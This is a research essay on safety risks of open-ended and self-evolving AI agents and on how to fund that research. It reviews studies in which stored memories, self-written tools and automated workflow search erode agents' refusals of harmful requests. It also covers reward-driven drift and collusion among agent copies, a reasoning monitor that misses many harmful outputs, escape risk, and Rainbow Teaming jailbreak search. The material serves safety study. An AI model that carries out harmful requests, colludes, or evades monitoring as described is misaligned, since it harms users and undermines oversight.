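A rise in failures after such changes could have several causes. Let $F_0$ be the failure rate of the unchanged agent. Let $F_h$ be the rate after people have given it similar notes, tools or training, $F_s$ the rate after it has made the changes itself while working on fixed tasks, and $F_o$ the rate after an open-ended process has made them. Then

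$$F_o-F_0=(F_h-F_0)+(F_s-F_h)+(F_o-F_s).$$

The first term is the effect of changing an agent at all, the second is the effect of letting it make its own changes, and only the third is the effect of open-endedness. The experiments so far mostly measure $F_s-F_0$, the sum of the first two.

### Memory can weaken refusals

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran one of the better-controlled studies, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. After each task, their agents summarized what had happened in a short note. On a new task, an agent retrieved the three most relevant notes and added them to its prompt, while the model's weights stayed fixed.

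The notes came only from harmless tasks, on websites or in a simulated household. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how often the agents carried them out. With a fixed set of notes, this rate rose in all 21 comparisons (seven models on three benchmarks), by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. In further tests, the agents kept adding notes as they worked, and the rate rose early and stayed high.

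Long prompts can also make models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control in which they replaced the notes with longer system instructions, keeping the prompt the same length. The table gives the percentage of harmful web requests that succeeded.

| Model | No notes | With notes | Longer instructions, no notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
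| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless. This happened because the notes covered how to complete tasks but rarely when to refuse them.

Part of the rise occurred because the agent became more competent. Zhao and colleagues read the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that in some, the agent had merely learned the right output format from the notes. Without the notes, formatting errors had made it fail at the harmful task. On the household benchmark, this explained 38.9% of the cases for Claude and 26.5% for GPT-4o. If an agent is safe only because it fails at harmful tasks, any method that makes it more competent would remove that protection.

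Zhao and colleagues also tried storing notes about refusals. The agents carried out fewer harmful requests but began turning down harmless ones.

This study left out the comparison $F_h$, in which agents get worked examples of harmless tasks written by people. Those examples might have weakened refusals just as much. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) come close to making this comparison in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They wrote 40 short histories by hand for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each pairing past actions with feedback. A medical agent's history might show that reassurance earned good ratings. One agent with such a history recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

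When given a history in which a harmful action had succeeded, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that action in more than 60% of cases. Without any history, none of the seven models tested acted unsafely. This is good evidence that memory causes the failure. It also suggests that the failure doesn't require self-evolution, because people wrote the histories.

Agents that gathered their own experience also became less safe. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B distil strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Afterwards, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate to 66.9%. That is a useful gain from one instruction, but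 it reversed only about a quarter of the drop in refusals.

In a simulated service job, an agent's safety was stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed by round 60 after the agent granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent had apparently come to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test queries at each check, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. But if one such experience can cause a collapse, testing an agent only before deployment is not enough.

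### Changing the model, the workflow and the tools

Shao and colleagues also tested models that retrain themselves. The most open-ended system in their study is Absolute-Zero, in which a model invents coding tasks at a suitable level of difficulty and learns by solving them. Safety scores fell in every version they tested. The decline was gradual in the two models they tracked over 200 training steps. Additional safety training then raised one model's score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before it retrained itself.

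They did not compare this with the same amount of ordinary training on tasks written by people. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, cite earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety too, so without that comparison, this experiment cannot show whether self-invented tasks do more or less damage than assigned ones.

The workflow test's results have a clearer explanation. An automated search spent 20 rounds looking for a better way to organise a programming agent built on Qwen2.5-72B. The share of malicious requests the agent refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow made three independent attempts and combined them, with a preference for detailed answers. More detailed answers to malicious requests tend to be more harmful. The same workflow designed by hand would have had the same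 problem, so $F_s-F_h$ is probably close to zero here.

To test the tools agents make and reuse, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task invited the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive, and the second was a similar task with a security trap. Across eight models, the average unsafe rate was 65.5%. (They report "over 76%" in their introduction, which is roughly the figure for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight.) They didn't test how often an agent falls into the trap when it writes a new tool for the second task. Language models write insecure code anyway, so we don't know how much storing and reusing tools contributed to the unsafe rate.

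In a related test, agents had to package code from public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious fragments. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the time. When told to assess the project's safety first, that model refused 69.0% of the time. The agents had not modified themselves beforehand, so self-evolution did not cause their failure to catch the malicious code. Self-evolution would make the problem worse, however, because the agent would install strangers' code more often.

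### Learning from rewards

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that remember which actions worked well. In one experiment, an agent could solve math problems with a coding tool, which deducted 0.7 units from its reward, or by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2. A correct answer added 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Each agent worked through up to five easy problems before the researchers tested it on hard ones.

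A version of Qwen3-4B trained to use the tool did so on 57.3% of the hard problems at the start, but on 17.2% after five easy problems. Its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The version without that training also used the tool less after the easy problems, but its accuracy fell only from 54.8% to 50.3%.

On hard problems, the drift lowered the agent's own reward, although Han and colleagues describe it as self-interested. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, which lowered the reward by about $0.14\times5=0.70$ units per problem. Using the tool 40 percentage points less often raised it by only about $0.40\times0.5=0.20$. The agent had learned a habit that suited easy problems and applied it to hard ones.

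In their other experiment, eight copies of Qwen3-8B each decided whether to collude, and colluding benefited them only if enough joined in. With a threshold of four, 76.8% colluded without special training. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. But over three rounds in which the agents saw one another's results, collusion rose again where it was easy to achieve. When the threshold was six or eight, early failures discouraged it.

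The different thresholds work as a control, since the same agents moved towards whatever had been rewarded. The reward was fixed from the start, so the bad behaviour came from directed search. An open-ended search that didn't reward collusion might produce less of it.

### A benchmark with paired agents

Das and colleagues built the most careful comparison of changed and unchanged agents. Their benchmark gives a personal assistant access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant first works through ordinary tasks and can change one part of itself: its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools. The researchers then freeze it and test it alongside a copy that never changed. They used three recent models, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

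The changed agents failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%), while the unchanged agents failed none. The changed agents also completed more of the tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. One of them had written a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

The unchanged agents' failure rate of zero is largely a product of the study's design, because an automated search rewrote the test tasks to find cases in which the changed agent failed and its unchanged partner didn't. Das and colleagues say that these cases are not necessarily representative. Across all 3,435 candidate tests, the changed agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the unchanged ones 833 times (24.3%). The real effect is therefore closer to eight percentage points than to 44, and may be smaller still, because the candidates also came from a search for failures of the changed agents.

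Work on the benchmark also led to a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags risky plans. In a test with Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those from changed tools. A tool can contain a fault that doesn't show in the agent's reasoning, so the tools need inspecting too.

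The monitor's alarms would be less reliable in ordinary use, where fewer outputs would be harmful than the roughly 41% in the test. If only 1% were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 14 false alarms for every correct one. The monitor could still help as a first filter before a more expensive check.

None of these studies measures $F_o-F_s$. Researchers could start by comparing the full Darwin Gödel Machine with the version that always builds on the best agent. Giving both versions the same harmful requests after the same number of changes would show whether branching out makes agents less safe. This experiment would cover only one ingredient of open-endedness, but it needs no new system and would be more informative for a funder than another before-and-after comparison.

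Dedicated work can be productive, at least on the hybrid route. Small teams found failures that nobody had measured and quickly tested several partial remedies. They also drew on the earlier conceptual papers. Zhao et al. and Shao et al. cite the 2020 agenda, and Das et al. cite the 2026 position paper. But the agents are language models with notes and tools, so many of the results would fit equally well in ordinary agent safety research. The results have contributed almost nothing to the from-scratch route.

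### Safety work that improves the search

Some of this research would also make open-ended search more capable. The controller from the 2020 agenda is the clearest case, because a method for choosing incentives that reliably produce friendly agents could also be used to produce agents that are good at making money or writing malware. Ecoffet and colleagues cite an early experiment in which human guidance made a search more efficient, and models of interestingness are also used for this. Better transfer between simulators would make agents from POET-like systems more useful in the real world.

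Sheth and colleagues suggest using overseers that are also open-ended and evolve alongside the system they monitor. To build one, researchers would have to make an open-ended process work well on a difficult problem, and they would then have two open-ended systems to keep safe.

The cost can be put into the earlier terms. Let $d$ be the chance of disaster if general AI arrives by an open-ended route, and $e$ the chance if it arrives by the gradient-only route. The total risk is $pd+(1-p)e$. If a project changes $d$ by $\Delta d$ and $p$ by $\Delta p$, the total changes by approximately

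$$p\,\Delta d+(d-e)\,\Delta p.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p$ is 10%, $d$ is 30% and $e$ is 20%. A project that cuts $d$ by one percentage point lowers the total risk by 0.1 points. If the project also raises $p$ by one point by making open-ended search more attractive, that cancels the benefit. If the two routes are equally dangerous, raising $p$ does no harm in itself, although general AI might still arrive sooner.

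A few academics probably can't raise $p$ by a whole point when investors are putting billions of dollars into self-improving AI. But companies have their own reasons to learn how to steer a search. Outsiders would do better to choose projects that do little to advance capability, such as measuring how far copies of a search diverge. Work on monitors is also fairly safe in this respect, though a good monitor could lead a company to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

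### How much work is under way

The number of researchers involved depends on which papers count as safety research on open-ended systems. The position paper by Sheth and colleagues has five authors. The four experimental papers on self-evolving agents have 40 authors between them, including Sahar Abdelnabi, who also worked on the position paper. Together, the five papers have 44 authors.

Most of the authors probably didn't work on these papers full-time. If each author spent between a tenth and a quarter of a year on a paper, the position paper took about one researcher-year at most, and all five papers took between four and eleven. These figures are guesses, and they leave out other papers and any unpublished work inside companies. They also depend heavily on what counts as open-ended AI, since including safety work on self-evolving agents makes the visible effort roughly nine times as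 large.

These papers acknowledge general research funding. Das and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, among others, and Shao and colleagues thank the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and China's national science foundation. Neither group mentions a programme specifically for open-ended AI. Sheth and colleagues urge funders to dedicate resources to the safety of such systems.

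A much broader group of experts has set priorities that only partly overlap with theirs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) brings together the views of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its summary sorts the priorities into seven policy areas, none of which is specifically about open-ended search. The areas include cyberattacks, biological and chemical security, AI agents in the economy and loss of control.

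The loss-of-control area includes oversight of automated AI development. Casper and Mindermann ask for ways to verify that AI systems supervising other AI systems are trustworthy, and for measures of how much AI research has become automated. If all of that counted as safety work on self-improving AI, the total would be far larger than 44 people. But most of it concerns gradient-trained models with assigned goals, so its value for open-ended systems depends on how well it carries over.

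## How much existing safety work would carry over to open-ended systems?

In 2020, Rohin Shah thought nearly all existing safety work would carry over to open-ended systems. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Newsletter #115*, he compared the agenda by Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman with the safety work needed if general AI came from deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward. He expected the two to look very similar, with "differences in difficulty, not differences in what problems qualitatively need to be solved". If he was right, open-ended systems might need more work on the same problems.

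### Difficulty or kind

Shah did see one large difference in that, even if people knew exactly what they wanted from an open-ended search, it was much less clear that they could get it. He thought most of the agenda's other topics, including interpretability, benchmarks and safe exploration, would be familiar to safety researchers. He particularly liked the idea of studying how training environments shape agents. For example, he wanted to know what an environment must be like for agents trained in it to avoid risks, including in ordinary reinforcement learning. Laboratories now automatically generate many training environments for gradient-trained agents, so his question has become one for mainstream safety research.

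Ecoffet and colleagues claimed that the levels of optimisation in open-ended search differ "qualitatively" from those in directed search. Much safety research is concerned with a powerful optimiser tied to one objective, because even a small flaw in that objective could lead to disaster. This concern applies less well to open-ended search, because the incentives there are indirect and the experimenter may even want agents to outgrow them. Sheth and colleagues made a similar claim in 2026, contrasting open-ended systems with models that have a fixed objective, work on bounded tasks and need testing only once or from time to time.

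Open-ended systems can change after they are tested, but so can many ordinary agents, which now store notes and write their own tools. Developers can't rely on a single test for either. The lack of a fixed objective is a better candidate for a difference in kind, since a system can't exploit a reward it doesn't have. But people judge both directed and open-ended search by whether the result is what they wanted. A robot vacuum that punctures its bag can score well on its reward, and its owner will still call it a failure. Open-ended search differs in that it gives researchers no written objective to inspect and correct.

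An experiment could separate the two views. Let $f(x)$ be the failure rate that remains in a directed system after researchers spend $x$ on some safety method, and $g(x)$ the rate in a comparable open-ended system. If the difference is one of difficulty, then

$$g(x)\approx f(x/k)$$

for some number $k$, so the open-ended system costs $k$ times as much to make equally safe. If the difference is one of kind, $g$ stops falling at a level well above the one that $f$ reaches, however much anyone spends.

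Researchers could measure both curves by applying the same safety method at several levels of effort to the Darwin Gödel Machine, with and without branching. The published experiments on self-evolving agents mostly tried each remedy at one level, which can't show the shape of a curve. A difference of difficulty could also be very large. If $k$ were 1,000, or kept growing during the search, the old methods would still work in principle, but that would hardly matter in practice.

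### Mesa-optimisation

Training rewards a network for behaving well, whatever the reason for its behaviour. Suppose a network learns to get through mazes in which the exit is always green. Heading for the exit and heading for the nearest green thing earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't show which goal the network has learned. If it has learned to plan routes to green things, it will plan just as skilfully in a maze with a red exit and end up in the wrong place.

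A trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, as this network does, is called a *mesa-optimiser*, and the algorithm that trained it is called the *base optimiser*.

A mesa-optimiser may appear by accident in ordinary training, and researchers can try to prevent this. But an AI-GA is meant to produce one, as Shah noted in the Alignment Newsletter, so reliably preventing mesa-optimisers would stop the AI-GA from working.

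Research on avoiding mesa-optimisers carries over badly to AI-GAs, while research on identifying mesa-optimisers' goals becomes more valuable. Researchers usually try to make the inner goal match the training objective. But if a search rewards survival and reproduction in the hope of producing intelligence, an agent whose goal matched perfectly would care only about surviving and reproducing. Researchers would instead have to compare the agent's goals directly with what people want.

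Gradient-trained systems have since moved towards Shah's description of AI-GAs. Companies now deliberately train agents to plan and pursue goals for hours, so they too want a capable optimiser and have to get its goals right. Most of what these companies learn should apply to hybrids, which use the same kind of model. It may apply less well to agents built from scratch, which wouldn't have learned human concepts from human writing.

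### What each kind of safety work assumes

Safety methods depend on assumptions about the system, and open-ended search breaks only some of those assumptions. The last two columns of the table give rough judgements of what would still work.

| Safety work | Main assumption | Hybrid route | From-scratch route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | People set the training objective | Partly | Mainly for selecting or adjusting agents |
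| Interpretability | A stable architecture | Mostly, if the search leaves the model alone | Only very general methods |
| Behavioural evaluations | The tests cover what the system can do | Yes, with regular new tests | Yes, with tests built for its world |
| Audit before release | There is a last version to test | For frozen copies | Very little |
| Safety cases | People can describe the system and its setting | Mainly arguments about containment | The same, with more uncertainty |

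To train a system on human preferences, researchers ask people to compare pairs of outputs, such as two answers or two short videos of a robot. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. If it gives outputs $x$ and $y$ the scores $r(x)$ and $r(y)$, it predicts that people will prefer $x$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}}.$$

Developers then train the main network to produce outputs with high scores. In a hybrid, the language model has usually already had this training, though the experiments on self-evolving agents showed that stored notes can weaken its effects. The outer loop could also use a reward model to discard candidates that people would dislike. Either way, the reward model has to judge outputs unlike those that people compared, because the purpose of an open-ended search is to produce such outputs. Sheth and colleagues point out that current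 methods for adapting preference models were mainly designed for bounded tasks.

An agent built from scratch may not need language to be trained on human preferences, since an early version of this method trained simulated robots and game-playing agents. Deciding where to use the preferences is harder. If the search rewards only what people prefer, it becomes directed search. If it rewards something else, people can still choose which agents reproduce, as breeders did to tame foxes, or retrain the finished agent. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that relying on people to guide a search can be too expensive, so they suggested learned preference models.

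Interpretability is more likely to carry over to hybrid systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change its language model, so existing tools would still work on the model, and people could read the code around it. A search that also retrained the model would make more work for researchers. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often name. Researchers train it on one model and would have to check or retrain it for each new version.

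A new architecture could make interpreting the system a different kind of problem. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the task to neuroscience, which has not yet reverse-engineered the brain. Some tools depend much less on the network's design. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier trained to detect one property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's internal activity. It needs only that activity and some labelled examples, so it could work on many designs. But someone has to think of the property first, which is harder when the agent's concepts aren't human ones.

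Behavioural evaluations don't depend on the architecture, because researchers look only at what the system does. They can give every new version of an agent the same harmful requests and count the failures. But a fixed set of tests misses whatever the agent learns to do later. Sheth and colleagues want benchmarks that change along with the system, but then a better score could mean either a safer agent or an easier test. Researchers could keep part of the benchmark fixed and let the rest change. They might need entirely new tests for a from-scratch agent, since harmful requests can't test a system that doesn't understand requests.

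An audit before release loses value with every later change. Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of making a safe agent unsafe. If auditors return after 50 changes, the chance that it has become unsafe in the meantime is

$$1-0.999^{50}\approx4.9\%.$$

If auditors return after ten changes, the chance is 1.0%. This is the kind of difference Shah had in mind, since more audits make the system safer. More audits wouldn't help if auditors couldn't recognise the new danger.

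Developers of a hybrid can avoid much of the problem by releasing only frozen copies. If a later version turns out badly, they can return to an earlier one, though that doesn't undo what the bad version did. Searches like the Darwin Gödel Machine already keep an archive of earlier versions. Freezing helps less with an AI-GA, because the product is a learning algorithm, and a copy that can't learn is much less useful. A from-scratch search could also become dangerous while still running, long before there is a product to audit.

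A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Some safety cases rest on the system being incapable of serious harm. That argument can no longer be relied on once the system gains new abilities, as an open-ended system should. An argument that the system can't get out of a secure environment holds for longer, because it depends less on the system's abilities, but it has to cover every version of the system. If a run creates 80 agents and developers want the total chance of an escape to stay below 1%, each agent's chance must stay below about 0.0125%, assuming that they all carry the same risk. More capable versions will probably carry more risk. Even without any open-ended search, OpenAI's agents attacked an outside company in July.

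Shah's judgement holds up fairly well for the hybrid route. Most methods still work, though they take more resources, as long as the search doesn't change the language model's architecture. More of them might fail on the from-scratch route, where dedicated researchers would have more to add if they could find anything to study.

### Which earlier safety work survived language models?

AI safety research has already been through one change in the kind of system it studies. Between about 2016 and 2019, many researchers worked on reinforcement-learning agents in games and small simulations. Language models then became the most capable systems, and some of the earlier work proved far more useful than the rest.

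Preference learning is the clearest case of safety work carrying over successfully to new systems. Christiano and colleagues popularised its present form in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. According to a history of the method published by Manning, its use on language models began in 2019, and it later became a standard way to train chatbots before release. The method needed little besides outputs that people could compare, which language models produce in abundance.

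The benefit of starting early is harder to judge. In an exchange about *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), one participant says that most of the follow-up research didn't work very well on GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. That research included debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and splitting hard questions into easier ones. The participant had expected interesting results from models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. On this view, researchers could have waited and meanwhile studied methods that suited small models. The same person thinks that without RLHF, developers would probably have found cruder alternatives that worked just as well. If so, the early work on RLHF may have added little, even if the method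 carries over to later systems.

Impact measures seem to have done much worse. They penalise an agent for side effects that nobody thought to forbid, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. One version from 2018, relative reachability, compares the current state $s$ with the state $s'$ that would have existed if the agent had done nothing:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr).$$

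Here $S$ is the set of possible states, and $R(s;x)$, between 0 and 1, measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. If the agent breaks the vase, it can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, so the penalty rises. A computer can calculate this penalty for a small simulated room, but nobody can list all the possible states for an agent that sends emails and edits files.

Gridworld benchmarks also carried over only in part. These small worlds of squares tested whether an agent caused side effects, gamed its reward or resisted being switched off. Researchers still study all three problems in language models, but they rarely use gridworlds to test leading systems.

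Some findings have also held true for later systems. Daniel Kang and colleagues, in work summarised by the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, trained image classifiers to withstand one family of deliberately distorted images. They found that this gave little protection against other families, and sometimes made the classifiers more vulnerable to them. Developers of language models have since met much the same problem with prompts.

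In these cases, safety work carried over if it assumed little about the system. Preference learning needed only outputs to compare, while relative reachability needed a description of every possible state. This suggests that behavioural tests and linear probes are more likely to carry over than tools built for one architecture. But there are only a few cases, and it is easy to find a pattern once the outcome is known.

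The precedent is also more encouraging for hybrids than for from-scratch systems, because hybrids keep the language model. A from-scratch agent in a simulated world would be more like the agents of 2017, so some of the neglected work might become useful again. Sheth and colleagues already cite relative reachability as one possible way to keep an open-ended search away from unsafe behaviour.

### Using open-ended search to test ordinary models

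Ideas from open-endedness research also help with the safety of gradient-trained models. Developers can test a model only for the problems they think of, but a search that keeps looking for something new may find others.

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one language model, the "scientist", invent tests for another, the "subject". The search begins with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the system gives the scientist a random sample from the archive, and the scientist writes a program that defines a new family of tasks, including instructions and a way to score answers. The scientist checks its work for errors and adjusts the difficulty to suit the subject. The system then finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards its proposal unless it is "interestingly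 new" compared with them. The subject attempts the new tasks several times, and the system records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if the subject consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 broad groups, at roughly ten cents per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers couldn't find online, but failed some very easy tasks. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't replace "dog".

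Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed fairly well with human judgement (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but they were slightly too generous and agreed less on very difficult tasks. This weakness matters because the most dangerous abilities of a new model may well be the hardest to score.

The choice of scientist made a large difference. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the same number of rounds produced 2,873 new tasks for GPT-4o, many of them stranger, such as designing a language for creatures that navigate by echo. A single scientist therefore misses a lot, and Lu and colleagues recommend using several. They also advise developers to use the method in addition to existing safety tests. They tried it only on text tasks that the subject could finish in one reply, so their results provide little evidence about agents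 that work for hours.

The search was fairly repeatable, although Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended searches are inherently hard to reproduce. Runs with different random seeds ended with similar collections of tasks, even though about a fifth of the scientist's proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds. But both models stayed fixed throughout, which probably made this search far more predictable than one that changes its own agents.

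*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) searches for prompts that make a model give unsafe answers. It uses a grid of 100 cells, each for one combination of risk and attack style. A language model alters a stored prompt to suit another cell, and a judge keeps whichever prompt draws the less safe answer. Because the grid and the aim are fixed, this is closer to a directed search for varied prompts than to an open-ended search.

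After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the grid worked against a small Llama 2 model. The researchers then trained the model to refuse such prompts. The success rate of prompts from earlier searches that were left out of the training fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model lost little general ability. But when the researchers ran a new search against the retrained model, the success rate reached 39%. A developer who looked only at the 0.3% would have badly overestimated the model's safety. Samvelyan and colleagues expect that repeating the search and retraining would reduce the rate further.

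Later work has extended these ideas more than it has tested them on new models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a doctoral thesis, has a chapter on Rainbow Teaming that largely restates the 2024 findings. Clune lists Foundation Model Self-Play (2025) as a third method of this kind.

Both methods could also help with open-ended systems. A scientist model could invent new tests for each version of a self-changing agent, which would partly solve the problem of fixed tests becoming outdated. The scientist model would have to improve along with the agent, or it would stop recognising the agent's most advanced behaviour. Lu and colleagues suggest also using the tasks to train the models themselves. A laboratory that did this would be using its search for failures to generate new challenges, which is Clune's third pillar.

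## How should a research budget be split between routes that may not occur?

To decide how many researchers to pay for, a funder needs to estimate how likely general AI is to arrive by an open-ended route, how dangerous that AI would be, and how much ordinary safety work would carry over. The funder also needs to estimate how much each additional researcher would achieve. Even in a very simple model, the right number depends strongly on this last estimate. The numbers below illustrate which assumptions matter and are not estimates.

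### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People who compare good causes often ask how much it would matter to solve a problem (importance), how much of it more work would solve (tractability) and how little work is already going into it (neglectedness). Owen Cotton-Barratt, of Oxford University, made this precise in a 2016 talk. Let $W$ be the work done on a problem, $S$ the fraction of the problem solved and $V$ the value produced. The value of a little more work is then

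$$\frac{dV}{dW}=\underbrace{\frac{dV}{dS}}_{\text{importance}}\times\underbrace{\frac{dS}{dW/W}}_{\text{tractability}}\times\underbrace{\frac{1}{W}}_{\text{neglectedness}}.$$

The extra terms on the right cancel, so the equation is true by definition. It is useful because the three factors are easier to estimate separately than together.

*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, turns the factors into scores, adding two points for each tenfold increase in a factor. By its figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, so factory farming is more than 1,000 times as neglected.

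A safety method for a kind of AI that nobody builds prevents no harm. The importance of dedicated work on open-ended AI therefore depends on how likely AI development is to take an open-ended route, as well as on how much harm an open-ended system could do.

Defining a cause narrowly can easily make it look better than it is. 80,000 Hours points out that malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole, because malaria is an especially promising part of it. A well-chosen question about open-ended systems will likewise look better than AI safety as a whole, so the fair comparison is with an equally well-chosen question about gradient-trained systems.

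Counting the people who work directly on a problem can also understate how much research bears on it. Few people work directly on preventing ageing, but much biomedical research is relevant, and 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress probably comes from that indirect work. It leaves the indirect work out of its neglectedness score and instead lowers the tractability score, because other researchers will already have tried many of the promising ideas. Most progress on the safety of open-ended AI may likewise come from ordinary safety research. If so, the number of people who have published dedicated work, a few dozen, is a poor guide to how neglected the problem is.

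The three factors help to decide where the next researcher should go, but setting a budget also requires deciding when to stop sending researchers there. Cotton-Barratt illustrates the difference with digging for gold. It may be best to send the first digger to a small deposit near the surface and the next ten to a much larger one that is harder to reach, so which deposit has priority depends on how many diggers have already gone.

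### With logarithmic returns, spend in proportion to expected harm

Let $p$ again be the probability of an open-ended route, and suppose that general AI arriving that way would do $h$ times as much harm as general AI arriving by the gradient-only route. The open-ended route's share of the total expected harm is

$$q=\frac{ph}{ph+(1-p)}.$$

If $p$ is 10% and the harm is three times as great, $q=0.3/(0.3+0.9)=25\%$. If both routes are equally harmful, $q$ is just $p$.

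Cotton-Barratt's proposed "law of logarithmic returns" is one way to estimate how much further research reduces that harm. Under this law, each doubling of the total resources in a field with many different problems produces the same benefit, at least over a reasonable range.

Cotton-Barratt derives this from the idea that problems vary enormously in difficulty, but hard ones are no more valuable to solve than easy ones. In a field with ten problems that take one researcher-year each, ten that take ten, and ten that take a hundred, solving each group brings a similar benefit but takes 10, 100 and 1,000 researcher-years respectively. He gets roughly the same pattern whether researchers always pick the best-value problem next or know nothing and work on everything at once, though returns fall a little more slowly in the second case.

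The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line while spending has grown exponentially. This suggests logarithmic returns, though Cotton-Barratt allows that the pattern may also have other causes.

Now divide $N$ researcher-years, with $D$ going to dedicated work and the remaining $N-D$ to ordinary safety work. Leave carry-over aside for the moment, and assume that a doubling of work prevents the same fraction of the harm on either route. Apart from a constant, the benefit is

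$$B=q\ln D+(1-q)\ln(N-D).$$

One more researcher-year of dedicated work adds $q/D$ and costs $(1-q)/(N-D)$ in lost ordinary work. The best split makes these equal:

$$\frac{q}{D}=\frac{1-q}{N-D}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D=qN.$$

The best dedicated share is therefore $q$. That is 25 out of a hundred researcher-years in the example above, or 10 if both routes are equally harmful.

Dedicated work may also be less tractable. If doubling it prevented half as large a fraction of the harm as doubling ordinary work, its weight would halve, and its share would be $0.125/(0.125+0.75)$, or about 14%.

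The formula never gives a share of zero, however small $q$ is, but this is an artefact of the logarithm. Because $\ln D$ falls without limit as $D$ approaches zero, having no dedicated work counts as infinitely bad in the model. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation fails near the beginning of a field, and dedicated work on open-ended AI is at that stage now.

The law also requires a field in which no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. A reliable way to steer an open-ended search without ruining its creativity might be such a discovery. Cotton-Barratt argues that uncertainty about how much work a single problem will take often makes the expected benefit of working on it roughly logarithmic too. The funder can therefore still use the formula to plan, but the actual results will arrive all at once or not at all.

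### Other kinds of returns

If returns don't diminish, so that the hundredth researcher achieves as much as the first, there is no reason to divide the budget. The benefit is then $qD+(1-q)(N-D)$, which increases as more people move to the route with the larger weight. The best dedicated share therefore jumps from zero at $q=49\%$ to 100% at $q=51\%$.

New fields may fall between these cases. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors. Returns looked logarithmic in mature fields and closer to a square root in new ones. If both kinds of safety work have square-root returns, the best dedicated share is

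$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2}.$$

This turns a $q$ of 25% into a share of 10%, and a $q$ of 10% into a share of 1.2%. Square-root returns diminish more slowly, so concentrating on the likelier route wastes less. But as Cotton-Barratt says, it is unclear how well a count of first-rate contributors measures progress.

Zero becomes a possible answer if the early returns are finite. Let $x$ researcher-years on a route bring a benefit of $\ln(1+x/k)$. Returns are then nearly constant while $x$ is much smaller than $k$, and logarithmic once it is much larger. The first dedicated researcher-year is worth about $q/k$, and taking it from ordinary work costs about $(1-q)/(k+N)$, so dedicated work pays only if

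$$q>\frac{k}{N+2k}.$$

With $k=50$ and a budget of 1,000, the threshold is $50/1{,}100$, or about 4.5%. The threshold for $p$ is the same if both routes are equally harmful, and falls to about 1.6% if the open-ended route is three times as harmful.

Above the threshold, the best amount is $q(N+2k)-k$. Out of 1,000 researcher-years, a $q$ of 10% gives 60 (6%) and a $q$ of 25% gives 225 (22.5%), not far below the simple rule. With a budget of only 100, the threshold rises to 25%, because the budget is too small for ordinary work to run into diminishing returns. So a field that has done little work on its main problem should do more of that work before branching out.

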